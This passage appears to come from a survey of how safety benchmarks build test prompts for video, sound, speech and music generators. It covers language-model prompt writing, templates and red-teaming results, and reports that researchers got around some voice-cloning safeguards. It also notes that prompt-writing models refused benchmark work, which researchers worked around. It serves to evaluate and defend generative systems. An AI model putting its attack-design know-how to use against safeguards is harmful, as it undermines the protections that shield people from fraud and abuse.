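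Diao and colleagues think the zero is probably due to Llama's stronger safety training. This is plausible, but the count would be zero whether the model refused or complied with harmless questions. Ability can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7B is about the same size. The classifier that scored the prompts is itself a retrained version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, so this model could learn to recognise kinds of prompts it wouldn't write. The classifier also makes mistakes. In a simpler test, where it only had to say whether a prompt would work on more than three of the six models, 68 percent of its positive answers were correct.

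The figures may not apply to video prompts, which only have to describe a scene. GPT-4 wrote more than a thousand such prompts for Miao and colleagues, even though they told it in the instruction what the prompts were for.

Refusals are a bigger problem when they affect some categories more than others. A model might write fifty usable prompts about trademarks but only twelve about gore, and soften half of those twelve. Counting prompts by category would reveal the missing ones but not the softened ones, which would make every video generator look safer on gore than it is.

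One solution is to use a model with weaker safety training, as Diao and colleagues did. They list this dependence as a limitation because such models may become scarcer as safety training improves. A model's settings can also affect whether it refuses. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GLM-4.7-Flash to write prompts. It refused in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, so they had to turn that mode off.

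### How the instruction shapes the test

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 carried out by people and 190 automated) to learn how much the wording of the instruction affects the result. They found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, whether they gave examples and whether they defined harm. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can give testers almost entirely different instructions.

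For an experiment on chat models, they then took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 prompts from each version and revised them based on the tested model's replies. With five tested models, this came to 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave valid results.

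Prompts generated from instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.4 percent without examples. When the instructions included a definition of harm, prompts succeeded 15.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent without one. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the model a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary and may trigger a refusal.

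The evidence for this is weaker than 20,812 results would suggest, because whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises it came from. Judging by the averages, only two exercises had examples and only two had definitions, so anything else those exercises had in common could explain the difference.

Even if definitions do lower the rate, that isn't a reason for a benchmark to leave them out. A benchmark needs prompts that fit their labeled category, and the lower rate may just mean that the model stopped writing prompts about easier harms outside it. Miao and colleagues gave GPT-4 both a definition and examples, which seems right.

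The findings on how specific the instruction should be are firmer, because Feffer and colleagues varied this deliberately. Prompts succeeded against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five tested models, 13.9 percent of the time when the instruction asked for physical harm in general, but only about 5 percent when it named a particular kind. They attribute this to strong safeguards around well-known dangers. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best, with a success rate of 22.7 percent across all five models. Overall, the kind of harm named in the instruction affected the success rate nearly as much as the choice of tested model.

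A video benchmark could have the same problem with logos. Suppose a generator's developers have blocked the name of one large restaurant chain. If the language model were told to write prompts about that chain, the generator would look safe. But it might fail on most of the prompts about trainers, cars and soft drinks that the language model would write if told to cover famous brands in general.

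Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", since an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody was asked to look for. They want every team to publish its instructions, or at least describe them along the 13 dimensions if releasing the full text would be risky. Miao and colleagues published theirs, but with placeholders instead of the examples for each category.

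## How do templates produce test prompts?

A template is a sentence with gaps, called slots. Someone writes the sentence and a list of values for each slot, and a short program writes out the combinations. This fixes the wording in advance, whereas few-shot prompting leaves both the scene and its wording to a language model. Templates don't require a language model, though most teams now use one at some stage.

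### Filling the slots

For the trademark category, a team could use the frame "[Style] of [actor] [act] in [setting]". One filled version might be "Phone footage of a café owner sticking a famous coffee chain's logo onto plain cups in a back kitchen". If slot $k$ has $n_k$ values, the number of prompts is the product of the list lengths. With ten acts, six actors, five settings and four styles, that gives

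$$N = \prod_k n_k = 10 \times 6 \times 5 \times 4 = 1{,}200$$

The list still contains only ten acts, each used in 120 prompts. If the tested model can't draw a legible logo on a cup, all 120 cup prompts produce harmless clips, which can lower the unsafe-output rate by up to ten percentage points. Adding a sixth setting is an easier way to lengthen the list than adding an eleventh act, since it adds 240 prompts rather than 120, but it contributes less to the test because the act is what makes the clip harmful.

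*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the chatbot benchmark that preceded AILuminate. Safety experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, and 32 templates turned these into 43,090 prompts. The hate category had 14 percent of the fragments but 63 percent of the prompts, because some of its templates had an extra slot for the names of protected groups. Hate prompts didn't dominate the overall result, because the benchmark graded each category separately. The paper says the approach is "highly scalable but lacks diversity".

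For the next version, Ghosh and colleagues commissioned 24,000 new prompts from three suppliers, an equal number for each category. Suppliers could still produce variants of a seed prompt, but had to submit and explain the template. Fifteen volunteers then each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism.

### Letting a language model fill the frame

A hybrid method is now common, in which a language model proposes the slot values, writes the finished sentence, or does both. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) tried this for an imaginary text-writing product with users around the world. The researchers asked Google's PaLM model for 100 harmful or illegal activities, 100 kinds of writing and the regions of the world. For each activity, a program twice drew three kinds of writing and three regions at random and asked the model for prompts that combined them. For each of the 3,269 prompts,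 the model also named the region and kind of writing and explained why the prompt was harmful, so no separate labelling was needed.

Radharapu and colleagues deliberately left the lists unedited. The list of harmful activities included circuses, landfills and horse racing, and one "kind of writing" was a stray sentence the model had written to introduce more examples. A person could have removed these entries in minutes, since the lists are much shorter than the set of finished prompts.

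About 41 percent of AART's prompts contained a keyword for a region, compared with under 3 percent in three sets written by people and none in a set produced with an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' method. This comparison favours AART, because the keywords came from its own lists and nobody had asked for regions in the other sets. In a more informative manual check of 120 prompts, nearly all covered the intended activity and region, but only 85 percent used a kind of writing plausibly. The mix of regions was also uneven, with five accounting for 53 percent of all mentions.

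*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) uses only one slot. Its CoPro dataset starts from 723 harmful concepts, and a language model writes a scene around each one. The model then removes the concept and changes as little else as possible, so that every harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart. As a mild illustration, a prompt about a man printing counterfeit banknotes in a garage might become one about a man printing party invitations there. Including versions that replace the concept with a synonym, the dataset has 226,104 prompts.

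CoPro was made to train and test an input filter, and the twins show whether the filter reacts to the concept or to the rest of the sentence. But a prompt can test a filter well without producing a harmful picture. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, kept the 723 concepts but used a language model to write new prompts around them. With the same slot values, the share of inappropriate images rose from 23 to 43 percent, so the surrounding text must matter a great deal.

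More recently, *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to prompts written by people. It applied seven kinds of change, two of which replace the place or the people, to each of 1,000 image prompts from a public red-teaming competition. Four language models wrote five versions for each kind of change, and a program kept the four that differed most. This should have produced 28,000 prompts, but the models refused some requests, so the final set has 27,650. The number of places mentioned rose from 58 to 535, though some increase was inevitable in a set nearly 28 times as large. Every prompt still comes from one of the original 1,000 ideas.

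A template for video prompts can be longer than a sentence. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models notice household accidents, generates its videos from a template with slots for the scene, a numbered sequence of events and the physical rules to follow. The template's sample entries describe a startled robot dog bumping into someone reading on a bench, and the book landing in a puddle.

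### Scenes and sound labels in TTA-Bench

Only 300 of the 2,999 prompts in TTA-Bench test for toxic sound. Most of the others come from templates or from systematic changes to existing prompts.

To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues listed 50 scenes, such as a family kitchen and a construction site. They inserted each scene into a fixed instruction for a language model to write 20 descriptions, each with one to five sounds. The model also recorded whether the sounds overlapped or followed one another, and people corrected the results. This produced 1,000 prompts.

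Another 300 prompts test unfamiliar requests. A program drew one to four labels, at least one of them rare, from lists based largely on AudioSet, a catalogue of sound types. The language model then combined them into a scene nobody would hear in real life. These absurd combinations were intentional, though they are usually a flaw in a template.

AudioGen and AudioLDM produced noticeably poorer sound from the template prompts than from 400 captions taken from AudioCaps, a collection of described recordings, while Tango and Make-An-Audio 2 were more stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are tuned to the language of such captions. Seven of the ten models had AudioCaps in their training data, and some of the 400 captions came from its training portion, so a model may have been trained on those exact sentences. In a harm test, a generator that handles template wording badly would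 look safer than it is.

### Why pairs of prompts help

Suppose a team wants to know whether a video generator portrays ethnic groups differently. A language model writing the test prompts without a template might put a White baker in a farmhouse kitchen and an Indian baker at a street stall. Any difference between the two clips could then come from the setting rather than the baker's ethnicity.

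*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses the frame "A/An [actor] is [verb]-ing [context]". Each of its 42 verbs has one fixed context, so baking always happens in a cosy kitchen that smells of vanilla. Combining the verbs with seven ethnic groups gives 294 prompts, and another 42 use only "person" as the actor. The researchers don't use a language model to fill the slots when they run the test, so anyone can rebuild the same list.

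Pairs also make better use of a small sample. Suppose a team fills 50 frames with brand A and then with brand B, and the input filter blocks 30 of the A prompts and 20 of the B prompts. If these were two unrelated lists, a filter that treated both brands alike would produce a gap at least this large about 5 percent of the time. Now suppose the paired results show that the filter blocked both versions of 18 frames, neither version of another 18, only A in 12 and only B in 2. The 36 frames with matching results don't help show whether the filter treats the brands differently. For the other 14, a filter that treated both brands alike would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 only about 1.3 percent of the time.

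TTA-Bench has 50 frames in male and female versions, 25 in versions for four age groups, and 33 that ask for speech or singing in English, Chinese or another language. The prompts themselves stay in English. If $A_i$ is the average quality for group $i$ and there are $G$ groups, the fairness score is

$$F = \frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \frac{100\,|A_i - A_j|}{\max(A_i, A_j)}$$

Averages of 5.0 and 4.5 would give a score of 10. AudioGen scored 1.41 for gender and AudioLDM 21.01, based on listeners' ratings. The formula discards the sign, so it doesn't show which group got the worse clips, and random variation alone will push a perfectly fair model's score above zero. The score also depends on the quality measure. For example, Stable Audio Open's gender score was 10.64 with listeners' ratings but 1.08 with an automatic measure of production quality.

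Two prompts that differ in only one detail show the effect of that detail only within the template they share. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of several bias tests for language models while keeping their meaning. The resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81 percent reduction to a 162 percent increase. The obvious precaution is to use several templates for the same comparison. *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025) describes a test with five, including "Act like a …" and "Take on the role of a …". The test used each template with ten neutral texts and made ten recordings per text, producing 500 clips for each of 109 occupations.

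Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by changing 50 prompts in six ways that should preserve the meaning: random capitals, a synonym, a misspelling, extra spaces, a paraphrase and stray punctuation. Their robustness score is the average ratio of the new quality rating to the old one, so 1 means no change. Make-An-Audio 2 scored between 0.85 and 0.87 for all six changes.

MAGNeT, however, scored 1.19 with misspellings, although spelling mistakes are unlikely to improve a sound generator. Part of the explanation may be that averaging ratios exaggerates gains. If one clip's rating rises from 3 to 4 and another's falls from 4 to 3, the ratios are 1.33 and 0.75, which average 1.04 even though the average rating hasn't changed. These scores all measure quality, but the same design could measure how much a harm benchmark's unsafe-output rate depends on phrasing.

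### What goes wrong, and what helps

Some combinations make no sense, such as a toddler in a customs warehouse. If two of the 30 actor-and-setting pairs in the logo example are like this, a rule that excludes them removes 80 of the 1,200 prompts. Software testers routinely use such rules, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which they reduce 36 combinations to 34. Rules only catch problems that someone foresaw, so a person or a language model still has to check the filled templates for plausibility.

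Prompts with identical word order are also easy to recognise. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that filters trained on overly clean synthetic prompts learn to recognise machine writing instead of learning the safety policy. It therefore gives the prompt-writing model a realistic prompt and has it imitate the length, tone and vocabulary. It does this for both the harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart, so that style doesn't reveal which is which.

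Paraphrasing filled frames helps in a similar way, but the language model may drop or soften a slot value. It can also spoil a matched pair by rewording the two versions differently, so teams need to recheck the prompts afterward.

Some harms don't fit a template. The 2024 MLCommons benchmark left out prompts whose harm depends heavily on context, such as a request for advice on persuading people, which could come from a salesperson or a manipulator. A template for fake news footage has a similar limit unless the team thinks to add a slot for the clip's caption.

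The size of the full product is an easier problem, because a team doesn't have to run every combination. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two slots (or three, or more) at least once. For the logo example, 60 prompts are enough to cover every pair of values. With four clips per prompt at $1.05 per clip, they would cost $252 to run, compared with $5,040 for the full product.

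The same paper cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal over 90 percent of software failures, but this may not hold for video generators. A covering array also leaves most matched sets incomplete, so a team that wants to compare brands or groups should keep every version of each frame it uses.

### Templates or examples?

| | Templates | Few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The team decides which values appear and how often | The team chooses the category and examples, and the model chooses the scenes |
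| Naturalness | Stiff and repetitive unless someone rewrites the prompts | More varied wording, but with the model's own habits |
| Cost | People write the lists, and extra prompts are almost free | People write or collect the seeds and review each new prompt |
| Reproducibility | The same frame and lists always give the same prompts | A new run usually gives different prompts, so the team must publish the finished list |

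Templates are better than few-shot prompting for measuring the effect of one change, such as a different brand or accent. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) uses bare prompts that begin "A video of" for this kind of measurement, and acknowledges that they don't resemble realistic use. Few-shot prompting is better for finding scenes that nobody thought to list.

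A team can also use few-shot prompting to write the acts and a template to vary them. Forty acts, each with 30 combinations of actor, setting and style, would also make 1,200 prompts but would cover four times as many kinds of logo misuse.

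## How are harmful sounds and speech turned into test prompts?

A test prompt for audio has to describe harm that a listener can hear. In speech, the harm may come from the words or from whose voice says them. A false warning that a town's tap water is unsafe is misinformation in anyone's voice, while "I have decided to resign" does harm only if it seems to come from the mayor. In other sounds, the harm comes from the event, its setting, or the tone of a wordless voice. The sound of breaking glass can come from a kitchen accident or a burglary, and laughter can be friendly or cruel.

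A speech test needs a text and a voice, and it can often use an existing text. There are few descriptions that a model can turn into the right noise for a sound-effect test.

### Rewriting image prompts as sounds

The 300 toxicity prompts in TTA-Bench cover five categories: hate, violence and self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, and illegal activity. Wang and colleagues adapted the categories from I2P, the collection of image prompts, and defined them by what a listener hears. Hate, for example, means sounds that convey hostility, humiliation or contempt without explicit words. *AUTEUR* (2026), an automated red-teaming method for text-to-audio models, uses similar category names.

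Half of the prompts are I2P prompts that a language model rewrote and people corrected. The model's first drafts kept scenery that makes no sound, such as crumbling cliffs, and described emotions too abstractly for a sound generator. They also rarely described how anything should sound. The researchers therefore removed the setting, simplified the language, added descriptions of volume, pitch and tone, and kept or strengthened the toxic terms.

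The published example starts from a request for a painting of a woman hanging from a cliff at the end of the world. I2P categorizes this prompt as hate, probably because of the picture that came with it. An early sound version has a spiteful scream and a howling wind. The final version has only furious, mocking screams, without the woman or the cliff. The rewriting added the hatred, while the original prompt contributed little besides its category label. If the other conversions went the same way, we can infer very little about the sound versions from results for I2P's image prompts.

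The paper describes the other 150 prompts as manually written, but a published conversation shows a language model drafting these too. The model first proposed prompts about people saying hateful things. The researcher asked it to focus on the sound, then to drop all context, and finally gave an example. The model returned four prompts, the first of which copied the example word for word. Producing the sound in that example would require words, although the definition of hate excludes words.

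Averaged over ten sound generators, the rewritten prompts produced toxic clips 87.7 percent of the time and the new ones 85.9 percent. This similarity isn't surprising, since people and a language model worked together on both halves. On AudioLDM, the generator with the lowest toxicity rate, the new prompts produced 106 toxic clips out of 150 and the rewritten ones 103. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new prompts cover more weaknesses and give this difference as part of their evidence, but it is far too small to support the claim.

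### What a sound can't show

Removing the setting makes a prompt easier to render, but also removes information about what is happening. This probably affects prompts about illegal activity most, because a listener can rarely hear that something is against the law. For example, printing counterfeit banknotes sounds like printing invitations. The instructions for TTA-Bench's raters list sirens and running as signs of an illegal or dangerous scene, but the sirens could also come from an ambulance and the running from a jogger.

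Fake news footage loses its false claim when it is reduced to sound. In the flood example, removing the banner leaves only rushing water. An audio version would need a reporter's voice to name the town, so the result would depend on how well a sound-effect model can produce speech. TTA-Bench has no category for misinformation.

### Is a frightening sound harmful?

Each of the ten generators made one clip per prompt, for a total of 3,000 clips. No ready-made tool could detect toxic sounds, so Wang and colleagues paid five people to label the clips. Two raters independently marked each clip as toxic, non-toxic or uncertain. If they disagreed, others labeled it too until there was a majority. The clips received 6,714 labels in all.

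Every disagreement needed at least one extra label, so the first two raters must have agreed on at least 76 percent of the clips. They may have agreed on more, because some disagreements may have taken several extra labels. Still, 76 percent wouldn't be impressive, since two people who each answered "toxic" at random 87 percent of the time would agree on 77 percent.

TTA-Bench instructs its raters to count any obviously uncomfortable or frightening sound as toxic, including screams, explosions and strange low noises. A horror film's soundtrack or a smoke alarm would probably qualify. Some of the benchmark's own accuracy prompts might too, since one of its 50 everyday scenes is a quarrel with shouting and falling objects. The toxicity raters might reject a clip of this scene that passes the accuracy test.

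The shocking category, which covers frightening sounds such as screams and explosions, shouldn't count towards a general safety score. Film editors need these sounds, and making one on request harms nobody, though a person could use it to harass somebody. The category is still useful for choosing a generator for children, because an app for small children shouldn't produce frightening sounds unexpectedly.

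A more basic problem is that all 3,000 labelled clips came from prompts meant to be toxic. Nobody used the same instructions to label clips of thunderstorms, crying babies or ordinary quarrels. If raters would have marked, for example, 40 percent of those clips as toxic, much of the measured toxicity would come from the definition of toxicity rather than the prompts.

### Results for ten sound generators

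The table gives the share of clips that raters marked toxic, for all 300 prompts and for two of the categories. The last column, from a separate bias test, gives the share of clips in which software found no recognisable male or female voice.

| Model | All toxicity prompts | Hate | Sexual content | No recognisable gender (bias test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM | 69.7% | 83.3% | 43.3% | 75.3% |
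| Stable Audio Open | 84.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Tango | 85.0% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 12.3% |
| AudioLDM 2 | 85.7% | 95.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 71.7% | 18.0% |
| AudioGen | 87.0% | 81.7% | 88.3% | 18.3% |
| Auffusion | 90.0% | 91.7% | 78.3% | 16.3% |
| Make-An-Audio | 91.7% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 8.3% |
| MAGNeT | 94.0% | 96.7% | 95.0% | 15.7% |
| Tango 2 | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 5.7% |

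AudioLDM looks safest, but its low toxicity rate may be partly due to poor voice generation. In a bias test with 300 prompts about people making sounds, three quarters of its clips had no recognisable gender, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of weak speech synthesis. Many toxicity prompts also need a human voice. The link between weak speech synthesis and low toxicity is an inference, because nobody checked how many of AudioLDM's non-toxic clips were failed attempts at the prompt.

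Other results give it some support. Expert listeners rated AudioLDM lowest of the ten models for sound quality and for matching ordinary prompts. Models with more clips lacking a recognisable gender also tended to have lower toxicity rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.66, though this is based on only ten models. AudioLDM fell furthest below the average for sexual content, which depends heavily on voice and breath. But hate also depends on the voice, and AudioLDM was only nine points below average in that category.

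Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in content filtering explain why some models vary so much between categories. But they ran the models on their own hardware, so a provider's filter is unlikely to be the reason.

Poor rendering could also raise a score. Non-expert listeners gave MAGNeT the lowest quality rating on ordinary prompts, yet raters marked 94 percent of its clips toxic. Under the instructions, chaotic, unsettling noise counts as toxic, so some of those clips may have been failed renderings that sounded unpleasant. Raters could mark such clips as uncertain, but the published rates don't show how often they did.

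### When the harm is in the words

Offensive posts can serve as test prompts for a speech model without rewriting. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* uses 413 English comments from YouTube and Reddit, 881 Chinese posts and 62 sentences written by the researchers. They gave each text to the speech models ten times and asked for a faithful reading.

The table shows the share of attempts that each model refused, with the share of texts that it refused all ten times in brackets.

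| Model | English comments | Chinese posts | Researchers' sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS (conventional) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| IndexTTS (conventional) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 87.0% (80.1%) | 36.1% (6.3%) | 71.1% (61.3%) |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 42.8% (13.6%) | 0% (0%) | 10.0% (8.1%) |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 9.9% (9.2%) | 2.4% (0.1%) | 0% (0%) |

The two conventional systems never refused, while refusal rates varied widely among the three built on language models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o-mini-tts, which OpenAI built from GPT-4o-mini-audio to read text aloud, refused far less often than the original model. The researchers suspect that the extra training weakened its safeguards. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. They attribute the low refusal rates for Chinese to a lack of safety training in that language.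 The Chinese posts may also have been milder or harder to recognise as hateful. Testing the same texts in translation would help separate these explanations.

The figures in brackets show how inconsistent the refusals were. GPT-4o-mini-tts refused 43 percent of attempts to have it read the English comments, but it refused only 14 percent of the comments on every attempt.

A low refusal rate also doesn't prove that a model read the text faithfully. The researchers ran a toxicity classifier on transcripts of the recordings. For the Chinese posts, transcripts from the conventional systems scored 0.8 out of 1, while those from Qwen-omni-turbo scored 0.37, even though it refused almost nothing. The model may have altered or garbled many of the posts, or the transcripts may have contained errors. Because the classifier processes only the transcript, it would give a flat reading and an angry one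 the same score.

### Adding the voice

Collections of offensive comments contain little fraud or misinformation, and they don't specify a speaker. Kang, Fang and Li (2026) address both gaps in *AudioGuard* with a benchmark called AudioSafetyBench. They collected safety policies from more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Twitch, and used a language model to extract the rules and organise them into a taxonomy. The taxonomy covers harmful sound events, risky voices and 15 categories of harmful content, including fraud and misinformation.

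A language model then wrote rule-breaking statements that people might make on such platforms. Speech software read them aloud, sometimes in a child's voice or the cloned voice of a public figure. Using different voices allows testing of rules that depend on both the speaker and the words. For example, a false flood report in a famous newsreader's voice is both misinformation and impersonation. For harmful noises, the researchers collected existing recordings instead of generating new ones, and mixed some of them with speech.

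The benchmark includes a harmful clip only if it sounds natural, clearly breaks a rule, and has a transcript that ordinary text moderation doesn't flag. Three reviewers had to agree on every example. The benchmark is deliberately difficult, so a filter's error rate will probably be higher on it than on everyday misuse.

Unlike TTA-Bench, AudioSafetyBench also includes harmless examples for comparison. Its English set of spoken content contains 4,275 harmful examples and 4,275 harmless ones that are easy to mistake for harmful, such as news reports and safety training. The researchers machine-translated 1,350 examples into 16 other languages and recorded them again in the same kinds of voice.

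The published scores measure how well filters judge recordings, not how often generators refuse to make them. Google's Gemini 3 judged the words correctly in 93 percent of the speech clips, but it got both the words and the speaker right in only 36 percent. The researchers' own filter got both right in 83 percent, but it had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's categories and on thousands of known voices, whereas a general-purpose model may decline to name a speaker. To test a generator, a team could submit the same texts and voices as requests and count the refusals and convincing results.

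### Voice cloning

In *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate describes a small test of six voice-cloning tools. Its researchers wrote five false statements, such as a politician admitting to misusing campaign funds, and asked each tool to produce every statement in the voices of eight politicians. The prompts work like a template with a slot for the speaker. Of the 240 attempts, 193 produced a convincing clip, though for some of these the researchers had to get around a safeguard. The tools blocked 25 attempts, and the other 22 were unconvincing.

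ElevenLabs blocked 25 of its 40 clips, five for each of the five British and American politicians it refused to clone. It allowed the clips of the three EU politicians, so its safeguard apparently depended on whose voice was cloned rather than what was said. Veed blocked no clips, and its failure rate was lower only because 13 of its clips were unconvincing.

The American organisation Consumer Reports later found that users could bypass the safeguards of five of the six tools it checked, according to Dataconomy's *Consumer Reports AI voice cloning tools have almost no security checks* (2025).

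There appears to be no large public prompt set for testing whether voice-cloning tools refuse misuse. Research benchmarks mostly measure other things. *RVCBench* (2026) tests how well cloning works under difficult conditions, such as noisy recordings. *VIPBench* (2026) tests how listeners judge cloned voices, which could help define a convincing imitation, but all 100 of its speakers are public figures. *Position* (2025), which calls for more responsible evaluation of speech models, says standard tests largely omit fraud, disinformation and other malicious uses.

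### Music

Music generators have even fewer safety prompts, and the available studies cover only parts of the problem. *The Name-Free Gap* (Nagarajan and Dong, 2025) tested imitation of the singer Billie Eilish and the pianist Ludovico Einaudi, using Meta's small MusicGen model. GPT-5 wrote a generic prompt for each artist, such as one for a moody pop track, and the researchers compared the results with clips from prompts that added the artist's name. They made 70 clips per artist across all conditions.

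To measure imitation, they converted each clip into a list of numbers that represents its sound, called an embedding. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the embedding of a generated clip and $\mathbf{r}_1,\dots,\mathbf{r}_{15}$ are those of 15 excerpts from the artist's recordings, the distance is

$$d_{\min}(\mathbf{g})=\min_j\left(1-\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}_j\|}\right)$$

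A smaller value means the clip is closer to at least one excerpt. Adding the artist's name usually made the music most similar to the artist's, though on one measure Eilish's name made it slightly less similar than the generic prompt did. Some prompts without a name also increased the similarity, so banning names may not prevent imitation. The study covers two artists and has no listening test, so it can't show whether anyone would mistake the clips for the real musician. *The Artist is Present* (2025) adds case studies of three other musicians, but no standard test.

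Tests for hateful songs also have to cover lyrics written by the service, because some services need only a topic from the user. ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, reports in *GAI Music Creation Tool Suno Has Been Weaponized to Promote Hate* that the song generator Suno refuses openly hateful prompts but lets other problematic content through. This is evidence of misuse, but without a fixed set of prompts it can't provide a rate to compare with other services. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports red teaming its music model Lyria 3.

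The closest thing to a harm benchmark for songs tests for stereotypes. In *Sounds Queer*, Weber and McLeod (2026) used a template that asks for a song in one of ten genres about a person, with optional slots for sexual orientation and gender identity. The resulting 1,200 prompts produced 9,600 songs from Suno and its rival Mureka. Each set of lyrics appears in two songs, so there are 4,800 sets. Most sets were positive about queer people, but lyrics about asexual and aromantic people often used images of loneliness.

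A benchmark for hateful lyrics would also have to allow for genre. *Music Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing music generators, has GPT-4o screen users' prompts and permits swearing in heavy metal but not in a nursery rhyme. Seed prompts should be easier to find. Weber and McLeod mention an earlier study that collected 100,000 songs from Suno and Udio and their prompts, which could be used as seeds for music benchmarks, as VidProM's prompts were for video.

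## How are tests built for harm that lies in a sequence or a combination of inputs?

A speech model can combine a harmless sentence about resigning with a harmless recording of a mayor's voice to produce a fake resignation announcement. Many video generators now accept images, audio and other videos alongside the text prompt, which creates many more ways for harmless inputs to combine into something harmful. A video can also be harmful because of the order of its frames, even when each frame is harmless on its own. These two problems need different tests because the first comes from the combination of the user's inputs and the second from the sequence of frames in the output.

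### Harm that appears only over time

Miao and colleagues divide temporal risk, in which only the sequence of frames is harmful, into three types.

The first type is a sequence of actions. In a mild example, a shopper drops a bottle of perfume into her bag and then walks out past the tills. A still of either moment would look like ordinary shopping, but together they show a theft. The second type is a transformation. In one published example, a man eating a burger turns into a pig. Neither the man nor the pig is offensive, but the change is an insult. In the third type, the meaning builds up from things shown at different times, such as subtitles. The example is a Times Square billboard that shows the first half of a swear word and then the second.

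The NeurIPS version of T2VSafetyBench counts these types as separate categories, which raises temporal risk's share of the overall average from 8 to 21 percent. This affects weak generators most. Most of the first models tested couldn't animate a sequence. If such a model therefore scores zero on temporal risk, and 45 percent in each of the other 11 categories, its average is 41 percent in the first version and 35 percent in the NeurIPS version.

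### Planning the whole clip

For most categories, a prompt-writing model only has to describe one scene. For a temporal test, it has to plan the whole clip. It has to choose the harmful meaning, divide it into stages that are harmless alone, and put them in an order that a viewer will understand. Something, such as the person or the place, has to stay constant so that the viewer connects the stages. The stages also have to fit into the clip, which lasted only a few seconds in most of Miao and colleagues' first tests.

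A prompt that shows a newsreader under a banner with the whole false warning about a town's tap water belongs in the misinformation category, since any frame would contain the false claim. In a temporal version, the banner might first read "Do not drink" and then "the tap water in", followed by the name of a real town, while the newsreader and studio stay the same. If the generator puts both parts on one banner, the clip is still harmful but no longer tests temporal risk. If it leaves out the second part, the clip is harmless.

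A reviewer can check such a prompt by imagining the clip frozen at each stage. If any single frame would count as harmful, the prompt belongs in another category. One of the benchmark's own examples, in which a benevolent god turns into a vengeful demon, arguably fails this check because a picture of the demon alone could count as disturbing content. Imagining the clip in reverse shows whether the order matters. The shopper would take the perfume out of her bag and return it to the shelf, which isn't theft, while the water warning would still make sense.

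A template could do some of this planning, with separate slots for the first state, the last state and whatever stays the same. In 85 of its tests, *VPA-Guard*'s benchmark, VVA-Bench, supplies the two states as "before" and "after" images, and the generator has to fill in what happened between them. A mild equivalent would be an intact shop window and a broken one. These tests don't quite match Miao and colleagues' definition, since a frame from the middle of the clip may be harmful by itself.

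*VPA-Guard* reports that the two-image tests succeeded 73 percent of the time on Google's Veo 3.1, 80 percent on Hailuo, and 100 percent on both Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.7. The perfect scores are suspicious, because generators usually fail to follow at least a few prompts. The judge was a model whose ratings correlated only moderately with those of human experts (0.546). VVA-Bench has 45 harmless control requests, but all are in another part of the benchmark, so none tests how the generators treat a harmless pair of images.

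### A starting picture and a text prompt

SafeGen-Bench tests generators that animate a starting image according to a text prompt. In one of its milder examples, an ordinary phone begins to smoke and then explodes. The video could spread a false claim about the product's safety, even though the starting image is harmless and the prompt doesn't have to name the brand.

Ma and colleagues collected the pictures first. For each of ten harm categories, GPT-4 wrote captions for images that might be useful, such as one of a celebrity smoking. The researchers then searched a large collection of photographs and videos, including YouTube clips and pictures from the World Health Organization, for matches to the captions. They did this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. If the match was a video, they used its first frame. They removed duplicates and unsuitable images by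 hand.

After GPT-4 wrote a text prompt for each remaining picture, people checked that each picture and prompt pair fitted its category. Starting with the picture makes the harm easier to divide between the two inputs, because the text can refer to what the picture already shows. The same picture can also be used in a harmless video. For example, a picture of hands beside a kitchen knife could become a cooking video if the prompt asks for chopped vegetables.

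The search didn't find enough pictures for violence, discrimination and illegal activities, which usually involve at least two people. The researchers therefore used software to cut individual people out of photographs and paste them in pairs onto a shared background. They also told GPT-4 to show discrimination through obvious gestures rather than subtle signs such as glances, which the generators couldn't render. That was sensible for the models they tested, from 2023 and 2024, but it makes the discrimination category less useful for testing newer ones.

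The finished benchmark has 392 pairs, or about 39 per category. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was, based on several of its frames. The table shows the average scores of the five generators and includes two of the ten categories.

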